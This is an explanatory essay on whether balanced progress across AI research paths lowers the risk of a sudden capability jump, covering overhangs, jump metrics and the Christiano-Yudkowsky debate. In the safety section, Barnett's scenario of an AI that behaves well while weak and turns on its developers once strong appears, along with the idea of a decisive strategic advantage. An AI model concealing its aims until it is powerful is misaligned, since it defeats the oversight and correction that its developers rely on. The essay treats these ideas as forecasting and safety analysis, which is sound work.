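# Does even progress across AI research paths reduce the risk of a sudden jump?

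## What are even progress, a sudden jump and an overhang?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves through several kinds of work at once. Chip makers build faster computers, researchers find training methods that get more out of the same computers, companies collect data, and programmers connect finished models to tools so they can carry out long tasks. Some of this work attracts billions of dollars a year and some attracts very little. People who study the risks of AI disagree about what to do with a line of work that has fallen behind. Some think developers should push it forward now, so that its easy gains do not all arrive later, when AI is more dangerous. Others think developers should leave it alone, because any advance brings powerful AI closer and leaves less time to make it safe.

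*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023), discusses language-model agents, which are language models set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools. Early agents such as AutoGPT had a following, but Christiano thought they did not yet work in practice. Companies were spending billions on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a good deal to overall performance, then a small extra investment could make AI much more capable, and somebody would make that investment once the incentives grew. Working on agents earlier would use up some of those gains before then. Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would do more good than harm, but he was hesitant to speed up their development on purpose because they would also draw money into the whole field and leave less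 time to react.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a broader argument of the same kind. He thinks it is safer for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) to come soon and then develop slowly than to come late and develop fast, partly because less unused computing power will have built up if it comes soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes his argument and tries to state it in its strongest form. "Takeoff" here means the progress from AGI, or from somewhat before it, to far more powerful systems.

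### Paths and how they combine

A path is a line of work that can raise AI capability, either as one component of a system or as a rival route to the same ability. The effect of a lagging path on overall capability depends on how the paths combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three rules for goods that a community produces jointly: the result can be the sum of the contributions, the largest of them, or the smallest. Hirshleifer studied how much people would volunteer under each rule, but the same arithmetic applies to technology.

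Gains from computing power and training methods roughly add together when counted in factors of ten. If a company uses ten times as much computing power, and a new method needs only a tenth as much for the same result, the two gains together equal a hundredfold increase in computing power, or two factors of ten. Better methods can therefore make up for a year of slow progress in chips.

When routes to AGI are rivals, only the best one determines the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not). Improvements to a route don't move the frontier while that route is behind. For example, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher whom *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* also quotes, recalled that training agents from scratch in a wide range of games had once seemed to be the way to AGI. Language models then came to look more promising.

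When a system needs all of its parts, the worst part limits the whole system. Engineers call that part the bottleneck. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, in which computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Suppose three paths stand at 8, 6 and 2 on some common scale, and extra work lifts the lowest from 2 to 5. Under the sum rule, the result rises from 16 to 19. Under the best-of rule, it stays at 8. Under the worst-of rule, it rises from 2 to 5. Real systems mix the rules. A household robot needs working hands, vision and a controller, while several methods may compete to supply the controller.

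Progress is even when no important path lags far behind what modest extra effort could achieve on it. Some paths can still move faster than others. A path that is slow because its problems are hard does not lag in this sense, since more money would improve it little. The agents in Christiano's example lag only if a modest sum would have improved them a lot. Nobody can directly observe what the missing effort would have achieved, so calling progress even or uneven always involves an estimate.

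### How to measure a jump

The usual measure of a jump comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would suggest. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress.

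AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through a simple case. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since 5 years really did pass, the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

size of jump = (gain since the last data point ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

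If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses growth rates instead of fixed yearly gains. AI Impacts counts a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress as substantial and one worth at least a hundred years as large. A 2007 advance in computer chess was worth a little over five years, so it counts as a small discontinuity. AI Impacts reserves "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, because a point off the trend line means little when the earlier data were sparse or noisy.

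AI Impacts treats first appearances separately. When a factory made the first scooter of a particular brand, the number of those scooters went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero. Every new product causes a jump like this, whether or not it improves transport.

Because of the subtraction at the end of the formula, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once has a jump of size zero. It has only returned to the old trend. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a shorter case for AI, in which two years without progress are followed by two years' worth of progress in an instant. The jump is again zero, though people would live through two years of change at once. Anyone worried about what follows a pause therefore has to look at how fast the catch-up is as well as how far it rises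 above the old trend.

Whether AI progress looks like a sudden jump depends on the scale used to measure it. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat at any starting temperature, but Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. Lewis compares two popular measures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by merging many benchmarks into one score, AI progress follows a fairly straight, shallow line. The time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete by the time a person would need for it, rises exponentially. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5. Measuring a jump in years doesn't solve the problem, because it still requires extending the old trend,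 and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

### Fast, discontinuous, surprising, disruptive

Progress can be very fast without a discontinuity. Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a technique for generating images. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photographic ones. Over those four years, each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt far ahead of the others.

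Progress can also speed up without a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Even at the faster pace, each new model may still raise the best score by only a modest amount.

The terms used in the debate have blurred this. Many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. Raemon objected to the term on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument takes place. Raemon's post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, argues that smooth progress may well arrive sooner, since AI that is useful early can help build its successors early. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020) distinguishes between the steepness of the curve, any break in it, and clock time.

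How much AI progress surprises observers depends on what they can see. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen internal data, including scores of unreleased models. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who saw only the released models could have concluded that the company's Mythos model was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. That explanation doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included, so part of what looked like a jump from outside came from missing public information.

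*More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* suggests that AI could also take people by surprise if progress is gradual enough, because they may get used to each change as it comes and fail to notice how far AI has got until it is too late.

The social effects of AI don't always keep pace with technical progress. OpenAI was shocked by how quickly people took up ChatGPT, according to its *AI for self empowerment* (2026). Use of a model can grow suddenly whether or not the model is a large advance on the one before. Conversely, a company could make a large advance in its laboratory but release nothing, and nobody's work would change for months.

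### Overhangs

An overhang is unused potential that would let capabilities rise quickly once an obstacle is gone. The obstacle might be a missing idea, a lack of interest or a law.

A hardware overhang is computing power that developers could use at once if they had better software or permission to train. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude of training computation. If a rule limits training runs to 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the leading companies could quickly carry out useful runs of 10^28, the overhang is two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. Chips add to the overhang only to the extent that a company would know how to use them to train a better model, and a company that has never attempted a run that large may waste much of the computation.

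Running a model takes far less computing than training it. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 processors to train and perhaps eight to run. Computers bought for training could therefore run many copies of the trained model, and some people use "overhang" to mean this mismatch.

A capability overhang is the set of abilities that existing models do not yet show but could with better prompting, tools or further training. The neglected agents of 2023 are the standard example. If the underlying models were already good enough for much harder work, a better design around them would have made that work possible without a larger model. This kind of overhang is harder to measure than spare chips, because the usual way to find out what a model could do with better tools is to build them.

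More recently, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* has used "capability overhang" in a different sense, for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026), writing as head of the company's programme for governments, applies the term to differences between users. He reports that the typical power user draws on about seven times as much of the models' advanced "thinking" as the typical user, and that some countries use three times as much per person as others. Closing this adoption gap could change an economy a great deal, possibly quite suddenly, but would not by itself make the best AI systems more capable.

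### Why suddenness matters for safety

Safety work and regulation take time, and much of that work requires an existing system to examine. Developers can test a system for dangerous behaviour only when they have it, or one much like it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* adds that developers may use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. This depends on successive generations being close in capability, because a model may be unable to check a far more capable successor. Legislators also usually respond to capabilities they can already see, and then need time to draft and apply a rule.

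Barnett illustrates the contrast with an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns against its developers when it is strong. If systems improve in small steps, developers can catch some of them misbehaving, shut them down and learn from the failure, with slightly older AI systems helping to keep watch. Barnett compares the likely damage in this case to that of a bad product launch. If one system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it, its developers have to get its aims right the first time.

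A jump can also favour whoever makes it. A company or government that gains many years of progress in one advance might acquire a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody else can stop or control it. AI Impacts considers that outcome arguably impossible without some large discontinuity. Barnett is less sure, and points to the European powers that conquered much of the world with rifles, a weapon that had improved gradually. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* argues that a company can probably keep its work secret for at least a few months, and that this may be enough of a head start if progress is fast enough.

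## Why would progress on many paths at once make a jump less likely?

One discovery can put a team far ahead of everyone else if it is big enough. When AI improves through many small discoveries, each is worth little on its own, so other teams can keep up. The economist Robin Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it depends on a few big discoveries. He thinks AI progress is about as lumpy as progress in other fields, which is not very lumpy. He therefore expects many AI systems of similar ability to change the world together.

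### Averaging over many parts

Complicated products often improve more steadily than any of their parts. An aircraft maker has separate teams for engines, wings, materials and software. In a given year, one team may make a large improvement and another may make none, while the aircraft as a whole improves by roughly the usual amount. The same may hold for AI, where each path itself has many parts, such as the networks that link chips and the code that keeps them in use.

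Suppose a field has n paths whose gains add up. Each path gains m units a year on average, with a standard deviation of s (roughly, the typical distance between one year's gain and the average). If the paths are independent, good years on some of them partly cancel bad years on others. The total gain then averages n × m, but its standard deviation is only √n × s. Relative to the average gain, the variability is:

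(√n × s) ÷ (n × m) = (1 ÷ √n) × (s ÷ m)

With 25 independent paths, total progress is therefore only a fifth (0.20) as variable as progress on one path.

The same arithmetic applies to discoveries within a single path. If a field averages four useful discoveries a year, made at random times, the yearly number typically varies by about two, or half the average. If it averages a hundred, the number varies by about ten, or a tenth of the average. A field can therefore progress smoothly even when everyone works on the same component, as long as the discoveries are small and numerous.

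Hanson thinks progress usually comes from many small improvements. He points to a large literature on innovation, which finds that they account for most of the value, and he sees the same pattern so far in computer science and AI. Christiano took a similar view in a September 2021 online discussion with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that AI will improve very suddenly. Christiano said the law of large numbers already applied to deep learning, because each new change to the design of models mattered less than the ones before.

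One of his examples was the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models and probably the best-known discovery in the field. Christiano believed that a well-tuned version of the older design it replaced would lag by only about a factor of three at language modelling. Yudkowsky doubted that figure. Christiano also allowed that a single innovation might help on an important task as much as making the model ten times larger, but he expected such innovations to account for a minority of the progress.

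### Shared causes and very large discoveries

AI's paths are not independent. They use the same chips, researchers move between them, and a training method invented for text may also work for images or computer code. A chip shortage would slow nearly all of them in the same year. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, which is 0 when two paths vary independently and 1 when they rise and fall together. If every pair of paths has the same correlation, then:

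variance of the average = s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

Adding paths shrinks the 1/n term, but the variation that all the paths share remains. For 25 paths with a correlation of 0.2, the bracket comes to 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.232. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the square root of 0.232 is 0.48, so average progress is about half as variable as progress on one path. Four independent paths would reduce variability almost as much. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a share of one path's.

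| Number of paths | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Going from 25 paths to 100 hardly lowers the risk of a jump once there is much correlation between them. The values of r here are only illustrative, and the true value could change over time. It would probably rise if the same AI models began doing much of the research on every path.

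The formula also assumes that all paths matter equally. If one path supplies half of all progress and 24 others share the rest, the variability is 0.51 even with no correlation. A field can have many active paths and still depend mostly on one, such as the growth of computing power.

A more serious problem is that averaging mainly reduces ordinary variation, which rarely produces large jumps. Suppose yearly gains on each path follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the average gain. With a single path, progress would be at least double the usual amount in about one year out of six. With 25 independent paths, that would happen once in 3.5 million years, and with 25 paths correlated at 0.2, about once in fifty. But doubling a year's progress is a jump of only one year on AI Impacts' measure. A ten-year jump requires eleven times the usual gain, which even a single path would almost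 never produce under a bell curve.

A jump that large has to come from a discovery far outside the normal range. Suppose each of 25 paths usually gains 1 unit a year, and a discovery on one of them is worth 250. The whole field then makes ten years of progress at once, and steady work on the other 24 paths does not make the jump smaller. Averaging therefore protects against large jumps only to the extent that such discoveries are rare.

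Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a single large advance should change estimates of the chance of a jump. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and soon surpassed everything before it. Hanson answered that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed, although two big AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence. His answer is reasonable if the earlier estimate already allowed for big advances. But the earthquake comparison fits poorly with an expectation of smooth progress, because a few of the largest earthquakes release most of the energy.

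Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning is lumpier than other fields. Once researchers adjust for the average number of citations in each field, the citations of individual papers follow nearly the same distribution in most fields. If machine learning were lumpier, Hanson would expect its citations to be concentrated in unusually few papers, and he predicted that they would not be. He acknowledged that citations might reflect how a paper ranks within its field rather than the size of the advance. Even if machine learning turned out to be typical, an occasional very large advance could still occur, because the usual distribution is already very uneven, with some papers getting many times the average.

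Averaging also depends on gains adding up. When routes are rivals and only the best one counts, spreading effort over more of them could make a jump more likely, because each route is another chance of a breakthrough. If each has a 1 percent chance a year of a breakthrough that carries it far past the current leader, 25 independent routes give a 22 percent chance a year of at least one such jump.

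How much this matters depends on whether new routes start out better than existing ones. Cotra, summarising Christiano's view, said that a big innovation usually starts as a very poor product, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and takes a lot of work to become useful. If so, people can usually watch a new route improve for some time before it overtakes the old one.

### Why heavy investment should find large gains early

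Averaging is an argument for having many active paths, whether or not they progress evenly. The argument for even progress rests on a separate claim about how thoroughly people search for improvements.

When many well-funded teams work on the same problem, they tend to find the large, easy gains first, and there may be several ways to find each one. Later discoveries are smaller or harder to find. In the transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress, Christiano said that the leading projects had already found the easy gains. He would be surprised to see research produce something worth far more than it cost, except perhaps in a case somebody had selected because it worked well. In a neglected area, large gains can remain for years because nobody has looked for them.

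Christiano used this to explain DeepMind's progress in Go. For decades, programs had improved fairly steadily, by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. He estimated that DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which meant sixteen years of progress at that rate in roughly five years. Some of the gain came from using more hardware during play, and the rating method probably exaggerated it. After allowing for both, he guessed that the system was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which is about where AI Impacts starts to call a jump substantial.

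Christiano thought the jump in Go was possible because so few people had been working on the problem. Individual programmers had set the earlier records, so extra effort could achieve a great deal when a large laboratory with far more money took it up. He expected a similar jump to be much harder in the parts of AI that matter to the economy, because companies would already be spending heavily on them.

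Christiano gave a similar answer to an argument from evolution. Human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet humans build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees do not, which suggests that a small change in design can greatly increase ability. He replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so easy improvements in that ability could go unused. Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales would leap once it did. On this argument, AI companies won't ignore such an obvious gain for years, and their systems will improve in a well-rounded way without building up overhangs.

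Yudkowsky answered that the human case is evidence about which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. If a small addition to a design can bring that many abilities at once, AI developers may come across such an addition too.

Yudkowsky also doubted that companies search as thoroughly as Christiano's argument requires. He said the argument works only if there are no "secrets" left, the investor Peter Thiel's term for useful facts that someone could discover but that most people don't yet know. It also requires that nobody be able to spend a billion dollars on the crucial path before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thought the history of technology didn't fit these conditions. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all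 spending on transport. Companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, but no other team of its size, with a large company's specialised chips, was trying to build anything like it. He added that even financial markets, where thousands of people can profit by acting early, sometimes react late and then move abruptly.

These examples weaken the claim that a rich industry must progress smoothly. High total spending on AI is weak evidence that anyone has properly tried a particular path, and Christiano later worried that developers had neglected language-model agents. But the examples fit the narrower claim that heavy investment makes a jump less likely on the paths that receive it, since the surprises came from areas where few people were working.

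How fast investment grows also matters. Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. With that much new money, researchers could find many untried improvements at once, for the same reason that DeepMind could in Go.

### Slightly worse systems come first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument for smooth progress. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than one that could transform the world would still have enormous effects. Weaker systems will therefore have changed the economy before the most powerful one arrives, and the last step will be smaller than it would have been without them.

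Christiano used this reasoning to predict that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also argued that if it is worth raising a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier for one that could merely transform the world, because investors would earn extraordinary profits for those six months. According to Alexander's summary, Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

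Yudkowsky agreed that there would be predecessors but denied that they had to be useful. A system can have 95 percent of its successor's technology but much less than 10 percent of the successor's effect, just as a machine that lacks one necessary part can be worth very little. He could think of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

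Even if a slightly worse version comes first, the gap could be short, and a predecessor that exists for only a day is of little use for safety work. Christiano expected a gap of years, largely because he thought AI would become steadily more useful and that companies would put each improvement to work.

Most people would also notice the predecessors only if they were in use, and Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent much of that use. He suggested that a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when a far more dangerous system arrived. Christiano replied that much of the early growth would come from factories, robots, chips and data centres. He thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

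Yudkowsky accepted the averaging argument where he thought it applied. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he called world output one of the smoothest measures he knew, because it adds up many small things and production has so many stages that improving one hardly changes the total. He therefore did not expect it to give much warning. The total can grow steadily while one component makes a large jump, and that component may be what matters for AI safety. Christiano's forecast about economic output could therefore fail even if AI itself improved gradually, and steady economic growth would not show that AI was improving gradually.

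### Do trends look smooth only in hindsight?

Many technologies seem to have improved along smooth curves, which supports all of these arguments. Yudkowsky objected that people often choose the curve afterwards, when they can find some measure on which progress looks steady, but that nobody knew at the time to watch that measure. He did not remember AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat professionals and then the world's best players. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20 percent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol.

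Alexander's summary illustrates the objection with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a slightly better test score, while the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Someone later works out how to measure its IQ and draws a perfectly smooth curve through both years. The curve is correct, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who didn't have the measure beforehand.

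A forecaster can also predict a trend correctly without knowing which point on it matters. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power and estimated that a $10 million supercomputer would match the human brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky took the earlier date as Moravec's forecast of human-level AI. He thought Moravec had been right about the hardware but wrong about AI because he left out the need for better algorithms. Christiano thought Moravec's book pointed to about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of the time.

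Christiano replied that he was not relying on hindsight. His graph of Go programs dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and he said he had made the same arguments then. When Yudkowsky questioned his use of handicap stones to measure progress, Christiano recalculated in Elo points, and his estimate of the jump rose from about five or six years to about ten. In this case, at least, he had not picked the scale that made progress look smoothest.

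More generally, Christiano thought that extending trends had worked much better than other ways of forecasting technology. He offered to make predictions about almost anything Yudkowsky named, including test scores, the value of coding assistants and the size of industries. In his view, Yudkowsky could say that events had proved him right only if he had predicted something that Christiano's approach would get wrong. Yudkowsky answered that he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be the trend to break. He expected some trends to break upward but did not know which, so a fair bet would have to cover a collection of trends.

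Christiano's reply seems right about Yudkowsky's track record, because a surprising outcome doesn't support a view that fits any outcome. Still, Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust a smooth curve when somebody chose the measure after the event. The objection is much weaker against a trend that people were already following, and a collection of such trends would fairly test both men's views.

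Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on a bet, but each named evidence that would favor the other's view. Christiano said that a large upward break in the relation between a model's size and its performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky said that if spending on individual AGI projects passed $50 billion, an observer should start to lean slightly towards Christiano's.

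## Can one missing piece still produce a jump?

An AI could get steadily better at nine of the ten skills that a job requires and still be unable to do the job, because a bottleneck limits the whole system. If somebody then supplies the tenth skill, years of earlier progress become useful all at once. The missing piece could also be an idea that nobody has had yet, and work on existing methods might not show how close it was.

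### Missing skills

To take over a person's job completely, a machine has to be at least adequate at everything the job involves. Machines don't acquire skills in the same order as people, so a machine that has just become adequate at the hardest part will probably be far better than people at many of the others. AI Impacts calls this the "uneven skills" argument and illustrates it with self-driving cars. By the time such cars are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. Cyclists could then quickly become much safer, even though bicycle detection had improved gradually for years. The first AI able to do all of a person's work might likewise do most of it far better than any person.

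How much the last skill adds depends on how fast the machine already is at everything else. Suppose a machine does a share s of a job and a person does the rest. If the machine's share takes negligible time, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. Automating 50 percent of it doubles the speed, automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the machine is k times as fast as a person, the formula becomes:

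speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share automated | Machine takes negligible time | Machine 1,000 times as fast | Machine 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 17 |
| 100% | no limit | 1,000 | 20 |

With the faster machine, automating the last 1 percent makes the job eleven times as fast as before. With the slower one, the speed goes from 17 to 20, which hardly anyone would call a jump.

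Whether there is a jump also depends on how the human share shrinks. If it halves every year, the speed doubles every year, and progress follows a smooth exponential curve until it reaches the machine's limit. If machines instead take over another ten percentage points of the job each year, the speed rises only from 1 to 1.11 in the first year but from 5 to 10 in the ninth. In the tenth year it rises from 10 to the machine's limit. Output would then jump at the end, even though the number of automated tasks had grown evenly.

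### People can fill many of the gaps

These figures apply when a person does whatever the machine can't. If a company could use the machine only once it could do the entire job, the speed would stay at 1 until the last skill arrived and then rise to 1,000. With a person doing the last 1 percent, the speed reaches 91 before the last skill arrives. That skill then multiplies the speed by about 11, which is still a large step but smaller than the 91-fold gain before it.

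AI Impacts also argues against its own suggestion that uneven skills could cause a jump. Cars won't suddenly get better at finding their way when they start driving themselves, because drivers already use computers for navigation. It adds that one kind of process often replaces another, and each replacement should cause a jump if the suggestion is right. Since large jumps are rare, uneven skills can't be causing them often.

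The reply fails when a person can't work alongside the machine. A computer may react much faster than any driver, but if it can't yet drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its speed. Software that defends a network against automated attacks would have the same problem if a person had to approve each response, because the attack could be over before anyone had read the request. In cases like these, the machine's advantage stays unused until it can do the whole task.

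Even when people can join in, they need time to check the machine's work and pass it on. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which neighbouring steps done by AI form "chains". In this model, productivity does not rise in proportion to the quality of the AI. An invented example shows one way this could happen. A job has five steps, each of which takes a person ten minutes. AI can do the first, third and fifth almost instantly, but a person spends eight minutes checking each unbroken run of AI work. The job then takes 44 minutes instead of 50, so the first three skills together save six minutes. When AI learns the second step, the first three steps form one run, which saves another 18 minutes and cuts the time to 26. Learning the fourth step saves 18 more and cuts the time to eight.

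Demirer and colleagues also find that the steps AI does tend to be next to each other, and that a job uses less AI when the steps suited to AI are scattered. This supports the idea that gaps hold automation back, but it doesn't show how quickly output rises when a gap closes.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that a product's quality depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, so ten tasks each done at 90 percent quality give only 35 percent. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes whether automating another task is worthwhile. A company may therefore automate several tasks together even though the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can also rise during partial automation, because the tasks they still do become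 more valuable. That gives companies a strong reason to try to automate the remaining bottleneck, so they are unlikely to neglect it for long if extra effort would help.

Sudden changes in single jobs may still average out across an economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of total costs:

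gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same gains as the simple one: 2, 10 and 100 times. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use in their projections, the gains are only about 1.3, 2.7 and 7 times. The match at 1/2 is something of a coincidence, because their calculation keeps people in the work they were already doing, while the worker in the simple example spends the time saved on the part that machines can't do.

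Under these assumptions, even very powerful AI adds little to output while many tasks still need people. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 1/2. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by about 18 percent at σ = 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the decades ahead. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its earlier trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, but only if machines can eventually do every task. At the slower rate, the simulated future looks the same for about 75 years whether people always keep a few tasks or eventually keep none. Economic statistics might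 therefore not show whether machines will ever do every task.

The last gaps may also close slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where automation depends on accumulating data. Even when machines eventually take over every task, the share done by people shrinks in the long run only as a power of time. For example, if that share were proportional to 1 ÷ t and stood at 10 percent in year 10, it would be 5 percent in year 20. By the simple formula, work would take that decade to double in speed, which is far too gradual to be a jump.

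These results are reassuring if the remaining tasks differ in difficulty and machines master them one after another. Jones and Tonetti build that assumption into their projections by placing tasks along a smooth curve according to how well machines can do them. Their model does not allow for a discovery that suddenly makes machines good at all the remaining tasks.

### A missing idea

AI Impacts calls the case for such a discovery the "one algorithm" argument. If general intelligence depends on something simple, researchers might find it in one or a few steps, each bringing a huge gain. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, which might mean that intelligence is simple. Some people also suspect that the thinking needed to play Go would be enough for a great deal of intellectual work, if a system could also navigate other subjects.

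AI Impacts finds the argument weak. People have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. To be convinced, it would want strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. There may also be no missing algorithm. If deep learning is already the right method, developers mainly need more computing power and some adjustments, and progress of that kind is usually gradual.

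Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a crucial idea is still missing and that the human brain proves it exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all use more or less the same learning method. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that the brain evolved for other purposes but turned out to be good enough for science and engineering. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. He expects language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them, though he does not defend that premise in the essay.

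He forecasts an extremely sudden jump. Once a brain-like system does anything impressive, he thinks it will need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at two years or less. He also expects that training the system will take roughly one graphics chip from a gaming computer, so a small group could do it. He guesses that the new approach will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

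Byrnes expects such speed because a brain-like system would learn differently from language models, which became useful early by imitating an enormous amount of human writing. The brain-like system would have to work out much more for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human is hard, but Byrnes thinks going far beyond that takes little extra work. In the meantime, few people would fund or even notice an approach that did nothing language models couldn't already do, so it would be almost finished by the time it attracted attention.

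This answers Christiano's point that a slightly worse version usually comes first. Byrnes accepts that worse versions will exist but expects them to look useless. He responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea by saying that some discoveries take a long time. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He also asks what would slow the new approach once it had begun to do impressive things, since researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of how brains work.

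Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that inefficiency would slow progress. He said the first useful version of the new approach might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and reducing that would take time. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research with a big computer cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, improving existing products before the new approach replaced them. Greenblatt added that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers had needed many years to develop one. He also doubted the AlphaZero comparison, estimating that going from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

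Another reader argued that evolution works through small changes that are each useful, so the brain's method should consist of many parts that help on their own. But engineers also developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, and someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may still have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position.

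Greenblatt's reply is persuasive if early versions of the new approach work well alongside language models. Byrnes doubts they would. He thinks adding imitation would hinder a brain-like learner, much as a student would learn less by automatically repeating whatever other people said. Nobody can settle this without knowing what the new approach is.

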